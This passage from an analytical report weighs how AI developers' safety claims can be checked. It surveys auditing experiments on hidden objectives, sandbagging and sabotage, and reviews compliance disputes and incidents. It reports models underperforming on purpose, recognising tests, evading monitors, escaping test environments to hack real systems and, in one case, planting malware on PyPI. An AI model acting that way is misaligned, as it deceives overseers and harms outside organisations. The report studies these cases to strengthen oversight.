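| PIP | The company | TÜV Rheinland | Ruptures, then a government inspection | About 9 years | The founder; courts also held the certifier liable |

LOGZONE was the only case in which an official check worked as intended, and by then the company had been billing the Navy for years. The road tests and the government's inspections succeeded because they produced evidence that the company had not selected. At Boeing and PIP, the first clear warning was harm to customers. Harm from an attack would be an unacceptable way to learn that the bioweapon claim was false, and it might not even reveal this, since investigators could struggle to trace the attack back to a model.

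The cases also give reason to doubt that penalties alone deter false statements, because such statements were already punishable in all five. But companies that were tempted to lie and decided against it leave no settlement or court record, so a list of scandals cannot show how often the threat of penalties worked.

These five cases are also a biased sample because they leave out undiscovered falsehoods, which makes detection look faster than it is. Suppose each false claim has a 10% chance of being exposed each year, so that exposure takes ten years on average. After five years, only about 41 of every 100 false claims will have been exposed, and those will have taken less than three years on average to emerge.

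The sample, like those in studies of accounting restatements, also leaves out faults that an assessor found and the company quietly fixed, so it may make outside checks look worse than they are.

The Pentagon chooses which contractors to assess according to their importance and the threats they face, so its 357 assessments cannot show how common false scores are. It could estimate that rate if it assessed a few hundred contractors at random and published how inaccurate their scores had been, as the Danish tax authority did for hidden income. There are too few frontier AI developers to sample companies, but a regulator could check a random sample of the hundreds of separate statements in their model reports.

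## Experiments on finding hidden flaws in AI models

Researchers can plant flaws in AI models, ask other people to find them, and measure how often these checks fail. If they also include some models without a flaw, they can count false alarms.

### The first hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes an early test of this kind by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained a model to do whatever it believed would score well with reward models, the automated graders that developers use in training, even where the graders were wrong. They also trained it not to reveal this. Four teams then had three days to investigate the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

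Three of the four teams found the objective. Those three could examine the model's weights and search its training data. The fourth could only send the model questions and read its answers, and it failed.

The result suggests that access matters a great deal, but one failed team is weak evidence, since its members may have been less lucky. Later work on the same model supports the same conclusion. Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* found that tools for inspecting the model's internal workings and for searching its training data were key to winning.

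### Automated auditors

That later work replaced the human teams with AI agents. A human team can play such a game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer, but researchers can restart an agent from scratch as often as they like. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Both figures may overstate the agents' ability, because the researchers had used the same game to develop them. Another agent, which held hundreds of conversations with each model, found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read the suspicious transcripts.

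*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 56 models. The researchers planted one of 14 behaviours in each model, such as inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained it not to confess. The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so a newer one might do better. The agent investigated each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs when the agent could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% when it also had the best of the additional tools.

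The best tool used a second AI model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue as plain text. Most public chat products do not let users prompt a model this way. Tools that instead examined the target model's internal workings helped find flaws in some models but hindered the search in others.

Success also depended heavily on how the researchers trained the flawed model. Averaged across all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool beat plain chat by more than about two percentage points. Nobody knows which group a naturally flawed model would resemble, so none of these percentages can be taken as the rate at which a real audit would find flaws.

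The agent sometimes performed worse with more evidence. When it received summaries of tests that another program had run, it questioned the model about a third as often and did slightly worse overall, at 30.9%. It tended to follow leads from the summaries and miss behaviours it would otherwise have found. A human auditor who starts with a large set of the developer's own test results could make the same mistake.

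### Models that underperform on purpose

For the bioweapon claim, the most worrying hidden flaw is sandbagging, where a model scores below its true ability. A model that scores 40% on the virology test, for example, might be able to score 70%. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners, tested whether auditors could detect this. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged on at least one test, and a second team had to identify which models were sandbagging.

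In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours. They could question the models and examine their internal workings, but not train them. They caught one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly accused all three honest models. They reported being "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was the other sandbagger.

In the second phase they had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on a few worked examples. They now identified Cedar as a sandbagger, but judged the sandbagger they had caught before to be honest, and still misclassified two of the three honest models. They classified one model in five correctly in the first phase and two in five in the second, which is slightly fewer than the half that coin tosses would get right on average.

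Training was more useful than the final score suggests. Training on a single correct worked example was enough to bring out the full ability of both sandbaggers. The auditors ran out of time to try this on the one test where the second model was underperforming, but later analysis showed that its score would have risen by about 35 percentage points. However, honest models sometimes improved too, in one case by 10 points on a hard science test, so an improvement does not prove that a model was hiding anything.

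Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove any underperformance, instead of relying on detecting it. An outside tester could do the same with the virology test. If a little training raised the score from 40% to 70%, the tester could report the higher figure without deciding whether the model had been sandbagging.

Training access may also help expose other flaws. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that a small amount of training on a fixed set of examples revealed planted behaviours, even when the auditor did not know what triggered them. The paper does not compare the method with other ways of auditing.

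### Saboteurs that did not hide

Auditors do much better when a model doesn't try to hide its flaw. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and added two harmless ones. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test transcripts. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to review the results and classified all five models correctly.

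The agent's report exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually flagged the incriminating transcripts for the other two, but it lost this evidence when it averaged and summarised thousands of results. The researcher found it by reading the transcripts with the most alarming scores. Automation makes audits much cheaper, but without a human reader this one would have passed two saboteurs.

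### How often auditors accuse a clean model

Some of the auditors with the highest catch rates flag nearly every model they examine. In *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026), researchers trained a model to write insecure code when it appeared to be working with other AI agents. An AI auditor concluded that this model had a hidden policy in all ten of its attempts, but it also concluded that a clean model had one in nine out of ten, so its verdicts barely distinguished the two. Its explanations were much more informative, because it named the right trigger in nine of ten attempts on the flawed model and in none on the clean one. A regulator should therefore give more weight to a specific accusation that someone else can check than to a general verdict that a model seems suspicious.

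The way an auditor questions a model also affects what it finds. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor read answers from an ordinary Llama model with no planted quirk. When the instructions forbade the model from denying that it had a goal, the auditor reported a hidden quirk 92% of the time, usually a vague one such as keeping users engaged. Under two other sets of instructions, it reported one about half the time.

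Auditors can reduce false alarms if they accept missing more flaws. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) tested an agent that looks for customers who retrain a developer's model for harmful purposes. The agent could inspect the training data and the model before and after retraining. It caught 50% of the malicious cases and wrongly flagged 1% of the innocent ones. At those rates, if only one customer in 100 were malicious, about two-thirds of the customers it flagged would be innocent.

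| Planted flaw | Auditor | Caught | Clean cases wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden objective (2025) | Four human teams | 3 of 4 teams | Not tested |
| The same objective (2025) | AI agents | 13% alone, 42% pooled | Not tested |
| 14 behaviours in 56 models (2026) | AI agent with ten guesses | 35.5% by chat, 58.0% with the best tool | Not tested |
| Sandbagging (2025) | Human team without training access | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
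| The same models (2025) | The same team with training access | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Open sabotage (2026) | Researcher with an AI agent | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Insecure code (2026) | AI agent | 10 of 10 attempts | 9 of 10 attempts |
| Malicious retraining (2025) | AI agent | 50% | 1% |

Most of these samples are very small. At the usual 95% confidence level, catching three saboteurs out of three is consistent with a true catch rate as low as 37%, and no false alarms in two models is consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as 78%. Taylor and colleagues say their contest cannot provide detection rates.

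### How often models recognise a test

Auditors may also miss a flaw because the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models recognise tests by giving them transcripts from tests and from real use and asking which were which. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones. All three companies have since released stronger models.

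These scores measure what models can do when asked directly, not how often a model considers the question unprompted or whether it then acts differently. Treating them as a measure of ability also assumes that the models answered honestly.

Researchers can also look for signs in a model's written reasoning that it recognizes a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* (2025) that GPT-5 showed awareness of an alignment test in 14% of samples. Apollo later examined GPT-6 Astra, which expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). The tests had changed since GPT-5, but the older GPT-5.5 reached only 27.7% at the first of those settings.

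Astra behaved well in Apollo's tests. In one simulated research task, it falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs. But Apollo concluded that such low rates were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment, because the model so often recognised the tests and Apollo had only three days. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions a similar case, reported by Anthropic, in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment. Accountants can likewise issue a "disclaimer of opinion" when they lack the evidence to judge a company's accounts. A law that requires AI auditors to give a verdict should allow them to issue a disclaimer too, so that they don't have to guess.

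It is unclear how much recognising a test changes what models do. Within individual test scenarios, Apollo found no consistent link between GPT-5's awareness of a test and its honesty. *A Calibrated Instrument* also cites research in which models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. But Li and colleagues cite experiments in which altering the internal signals associated with recognising a test changed the models' safety-related behaviour. These findings could all be true if models often recognise tests without saying so.

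More realistic tests should reduce models' awareness of being tested. When OpenAI replayed about 54,000 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models, Astra showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases, far less often than in Apollo's scenarios. But an outside auditor can build tests from real work only if the developer shares its records.

OpenAI also reported that Astra, when told to underperform on tests, could do so without its monitors noticing. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, quotes the company as writing that if the model tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". OpenAI based this conclusion mainly on tests in which it told the model to evade detection, so it does not show that Astra deliberately underperforms without being told to. Transformer also quotes Marcus Williams, an OpenAI researcher who works on monitoring, as "very worried" that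 Astra does this on safety tasks it dislikes.

### How planted flaws differ from natural ones

Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Researchers usually add them through brief, narrow training, which can leave clear traces inside the model, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge. A flaw that emerged gradually during ordinary training might be more diffuse. The auditors also knew they were looking for a planted flaw, or that some of the models probably had one. A real auditor may examine dozens of sound models in a row and become less thorough.

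In other ways the experiments may have been too hard. The sandbagging models had learned directly when to underperform, so they did not need to reason about it in writing. Taylor and colleagues think a model that had to work out its own strategy might reveal that it was sandbagging, although it might also adapt to the auditors' methods. They also gave some of the honest models odd but harmless habits. In a practice round with simpler models, the same auditors caught one of the two sandbaggers and accused none of the three honest models.

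All the experiments also relied on the people who planted the flaws to hand over the right models, keep to agreed rules and reveal the answers afterwards. In the sandbagging contest, the rules barred them from some forms of concealment that a dishonest developer could use.

### A deceptive model and a deceptive developer

Suppose the model scored 40% on the virology test but can really score 70%. If nobody at the company knows this, the executive who signs the bioweapon claim is being honest, but the developer is still passing on a misleading result. This can happen without any scheming by the model. Taylor and colleagues point out that a developer might try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model and succeed only in hiding it.

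No penalty for lying can deter this, because the signer has not lied. Only a test can reveal the hidden ability.

The other possibility is that the developer has misled the auditor, by training the model to fail the virology test or by supplying a weaker version than the one customers use. Taylor and colleagues think their contest represents the case of a malicious developer trying to fool evaluators, and its results suggest that testing alone is a poor defence. But a company that deceived an auditor this way would almost certainly leave witnesses and training logs, which a prosecutor could use to show what the signer knew.

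A signed statement to the auditor could therefore cover the facts on which the tests depend. An executive could certify that the company had supplied the released version of the model and all its training data, and that, after asking the staff responsible, the executive knew of no training intended to lower the model's scores on safety tests. Auditors need this assurance because the developer controls the access that helped them most in these experiments. For example, searching the training data won't work if the company has removed the incriminating part.

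If a safety team suspects that a model is sandbagging but cannot prove it, an executive who knows of the suspicion and signs an unqualified safety claim has not simply been deceived by the model. OpenAI published its doubts about detecting sandbagging, but another company might keep similar doubts to itself without literally lying. A certificate would therefore have to specifically require signers to disclose known weaknesses in the tests.

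An auditor who discovers that a model can do more than its scores suggest will not know at first whether the company planned the deception, suspected it or knew nothing, because the test result would be much the same in each case. The discovery is good evidence that the safety claim is false, but investigators would need the training records and staff testimony to show that anyone lied.

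## Disputed safety claims by AI developers so far

Researchers who plant a flaw in a model can check whether auditors find it, but nobody has a known answer against which to check a real developer's safety claims. Most disputes about these claims remain unresolved. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, attributes this partly to companies not making structured, standardised claims about risk that others could cleanly verify or falsify. The clearest disputes have been about whether a company followed its own written rules.

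### OpenAI and GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software, on February 5, 2026, five weeks after California's SB 53 took effect. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its frontier AI framework, the Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2026) reported that day that the framework requires OpenAI to put safeguards in place before releasing a model with that rating. Some safeguards limit what customers can do with the model's hacking skills, and others guard against misalignment, such as the model deceiving staff, sabotaging research or hiding its abilities.

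The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the required safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It argued that the framework requires those safeguards only if a model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed the model lacked this ability.

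Much of the evidence for both sides comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and that readers might think every internal use of a model rated High for cybersecurity required the safeguards. It promised to clarify its intended meaning in future versions. It also wrote that it was monitoring internal use of the model only after the fact, which did not prevent harm "in the way that would be adequate for a Safeguards Report". If the Midas Project has read the framework correctly, OpenAI came close to admitting a breach when it described this monitoring.

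If OpenAI's reading is correct, the dispute depends on whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks, and on its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. According to the system card, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model before release and found it still producing novel results after tens of hours of analysis. This finding also supports the critics, but the centre was testing hacking skill and its own specialists took part, so the result does not show how well the model works alone.

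OpenAI also treated uncertainty about hacking and autonomy differently. It had no definitive evidence that the model's hacking skills reached the High level, but assigned the rating because it could not rule this out. For autonomy, it treated the lack of evidence as a reason not to require the safeguards. If it had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about hacking, it would probably have needed the safeguards even on its own reading.

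Several outsiders rejected OpenAI's explanation. Nathan Calvin, who worked on SB 1047 and is now general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the framework "doesn't look ambiguous to me". In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project's own account, Gallagher reports that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and the AI safety researcher Steven Adler agreed with Calvin. In July, after other OpenAI models broke out of a test, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again asking whether the company had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment.

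SB 53's good-faith defence would protect OpenAI only in part. It covers false or misleading statements, but not the separate duty to comply with the framework. If a court agreed with the Midas Project about what the framework required, OpenAI would have broken that duty even if it had sincerely misread its own rules.

The defence would matter if the state accused OpenAI of misleading the public about its compliance. OpenAI's statement would need to have been reasonable and made in good faith. Investigators would probably look for messages showing how staff interpreted the framework before the release. In OpenAI's favour, it disclosed the ambiguity and the limits of its monitoring when it released the model, which a company trying to deceive the public would be unlikely to do. But OpenAI wrote the framework and could have clarified it before the release. Courts often interpret an ambiguous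 contract against the party that drafted it, and a judge might treat a framework the same way.

In February, California's Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The largest fine for a single violation would be $1 million. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the possible breach "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

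In the system card, OpenAI also considered the risk from undiscovered universal jailbreaks (prompts that defeat the safeguards on many kinds of request) "sufficiently minimized", primarily because they would be hard to find. But the card reports that the UK AI Security Institute had found one in about ten hours. With up to 200 attempts at each request, the jailbreak succeeded on 78% of the forbidden requests in OpenAI's test set. This weakens OpenAI's main reason for the claim but does not refute the claim, because OpenAI also relied on detecting and banning abusive accounts, and 200 attempts might well attract attention.

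### Other releases that seemed to break the rules

Gallagher describes two more releases that appeared to conflict with a developer's framework. In one case, xAI published a rule in August 2025 against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher replied that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with models that act on their own, as coding models often do. SB 53 was not yet in force, so xAI did not violate it, even if its explanation was wrong.

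xAI's later model Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, just inside the limit. The model may really have been more honest, or xAI may have trained it until it passed. An outside tester could help distinguish these explanations by using new questions that xAI had not seen.

The dispute with Google concerns an update to the "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3, released on February 12, 2026. The update scored 84.6% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises a new evaluation when an update brings "a material increase in performance". A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done more tests, which confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher suspects that Deep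 Think had been using this newer model all along. The timing alone doesn't prove this, but if it is true, the spokesperson's first answer was wrong. An inspector with access to Google's servers could settle the question by checking which model had answered users' requests.

Developers can also avoid such disputes by promising less. Before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law, separate from its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher says the compliance document defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, so an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed it. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility.

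Strict commitments can also distort safety claims. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Admitting to a dangerous capability could have forced Anthropic to slow down while its rivals continued. Karnofsky did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments. In February 2026, the company dropped its commitment to pause if it could not meet its safety thresholds, which reduced the pressure but also removed a safeguard.

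### METR's review of the misalignment claim

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models "low", up from "very low" in February (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic based the new rating on eight claims, including that its models probably had no strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from known misalignment.

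METR published its review of this argument on October 20. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

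METR's reason for the "low" rating, the models' limited capability, makes the rating less durable. Limited capability stops being reassuring as soon as the models improve, and Anthropic has already released newer ones. Good alignment training, by contrast, might also keep more capable models safe. A certificate that recorded only the rating would omit this difference, so it should also include the signer's reasons and what would invalidate them.

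The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. METR concluded from these examples that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers could not have discovered this by comparing Anthropic's public documents, but the reviewers needed only a fuller copy of the report.

The public report may still have been accurate, and developers can have good reasons to withhold examples of how a model evaded monitoring. SB 53 lets developers redact the documents it requires to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, provided they describe and justify what they remove. But a report can mislead if the missing material weakens its conclusion. METR's terms for its later review of AI research at Anthropic partly address this problem by letting METR tell readers whether its findings depended significantly on redacted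 evidence.

METR's May and November reviews of Anthropic's claims about automated research also found weaknesses without showing that the overall risk was high. METR cannot fine developers, so the immediate consequence of all three reviews was public criticism.

### Models that broke into real systems

In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' computers during security tests. On July 21, OpenAI reported that some of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through an unknown software flaw, then hacked into the model-hosting company Hugging Face to steal the test answers. According to *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026), Hugging Face's security team noticed suspicious activity, and OpenAI said that it had noticed too.

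OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and it found three break-ins that nobody had noticed at the time. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the tests connected to the internet. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic urged other developers to conduct similar searches. It found a fourth case, from January, while preparing material for METR. Meta and Google later confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN and The Indian Express reported.

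The UK AI Security Institute discovered another incident in its own testing. It had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute published its findings on August 4 and has since stopped enabling internet access by default in these tests.

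Freedman and Hadfield, who support independent verification organisations, argue that the public learned of the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins only because the companies chose to disclose them. Relying on voluntary disclosure is a serious weakness, but silence would have been risky for OpenAI because Hugging Face already knew something was wrong. Anthropic could more easily have kept its first three incidents quiet, since they had gone unnoticed for months. The institute's report shows that an outside tester can find and publish such behaviour without waiting for the developer to disclose it.

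The incidents led to a separate dispute about why Anthropic's models behaved this way. In July, the company called them closer to operational failures than to misalignment, mainly because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. According to Calvin's list of criticisms, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Anthropic also wrote to Congress that the incidents should be seen as a result of the misconfigured tests, not as a sign that the models had the wrong goals.

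Anthropic withdrew that explanation after more thorough tests. In the worst case, Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library of Python code. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic re-ran the model from several points in the record, each time changing the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it generally continued the attack, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had acted recklessly and that its reasoning was biased towards treating its surroundings as simulated.

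Amodei has accepted that Anthropic could have handled the letter to Congress better, but nobody has shown that the company knew its first explanation was wrong. A perjury charge would therefore have been unlikely even if an executive had sworn to the letter. Requiring the company to state its evidence might have helped more, because it would have revealed that the explanation relied heavily on the model's own account of what it was doing.

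Anthropic also acknowledged that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tested a model on a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. One of its new monitors would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to mistake the attack for a simulated one. In a reconstruction of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Before acting, the newer models always wrote, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so they could behave differently in a real system.

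METR agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents for an initial eight weeks. It had wide access to employees, whom Anthropic allowed to share confidential information, and to transcripts, including some from outside the incident period. Jurkovic and colleagues had far less access for their review.

### Government cases over false claims about AI

Most government penalties for false claims about AI have concerned whether a product used AI or how accurate it was. In March 2024, the SEC settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia had advertised an AI system that used clients' personal data to choose investments, but the company did not have that capability. Global Predictions had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". They paid penalties of $225,000 and $175,000, respectively, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

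In September 2024, Texas settled with Pieces Technologies over a patient safety claim. The company sold hospitals software that summarised patients' records, and claimed that the software made a severe error less than once in 100,000 summaries. The state's Attorney General alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, but agreed to disclose how it calculated its error rates and to warn customers of potentially harmful uses. The settlement did not establish that the figure was false.

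Later cases follow a similar pattern:

- **Evolv Technologies (2024):** The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the company of exaggerating how well its AI scanners detected weapons in schools. The settlement let some schools cancel their contracts.
- **Presto Automation (2025):** The SEC found that the company had misled investors about how much human help its AI system for taking restaurant orders needed. It imposed no fine, partly because of the company's finances.
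- **Nate (2025):** Federal prosecutors charged the shopping app's founder with fraud, alleging that workers abroad had completed purchases he attributed to AI.
- **Workado (2025):** The FTC challenged the company's claim that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98% accurate. An independent test had found 53% accuracy on general text. The settlement required evidence for future claims but no payment.

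Claims about these products are the kind that outsiders can check most easily. Investigators can find out whether a system existed, count how often people intervened, or test it on new examples. In the Workado case, a single accuracy test cast serious doubt on the advertising.

The FTC and the SEC also enforce laws that do not always require proof of intent. The FTC can act against a deceptive advertisement even if the company believed it, and the SEC can punish some false statements by investment advisers that were merely negligent. Such laws would be harder to apply to catastrophic risk if nobody had relied on the safety claim when buying the model. Anthropic disclosed in its securities filing that the FTC had demanded product safety information in 2026, which suggests that federal interest now extends to frontier developers.

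### How the problems came to light

The table counts the disputes and incidents at frontier developers by how outsiders or the company discovered them. It includes Anthropic's missing bioweapon filters but not the incidents at Meta and Google or the government cases.

| Means of discovery | Cases | Number |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own search or investigation, then self-disclosure | Anthropic's missing filters and its four security-test incidents | 5 |
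| Outside review of unpublished evidence | METR's three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | 3 |
| Comparison of public documents | GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3 Deep Think and Grok Code Fast 1 | 3 |
| Outside test | The UK AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5 | 1 |
| The victim and the company | OpenAI's models at Hugging Face | 1 |
| Insider | None | 0 |

Nine of the 13 cases involve Anthropic, which published long risk reports, let METR criticise them and searched millions of transcripts for problems. All three created opportunities to find fault. A company that did none of this might not appear in the table, so the count does not show that Anthropic is the least safe developer.

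Anthropic has since abandoned two of the claims in this record, its "very low" rating for biological and chemical weapons and its first explanation of the security incidents. It corrected both itself. All three comparisons of public documents led to arguments about what a rule or a company's statement meant. Outside reviewers who saw unpublished material could investigate further, though METR still had to judge uncertain evidence.

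No insider exposed any of these 13 cases, but that is weak evidence about whether employees will report false claims. In the earlier study of large American companies, employees exposed 17% of alleged corporate frauds. If they exposed AI problems at the same rate, and the cases were independent, there would be about a 9% chance that they exposed none of the 13. Employees may also have complained confidentially to regulators, as SB 53 allows.
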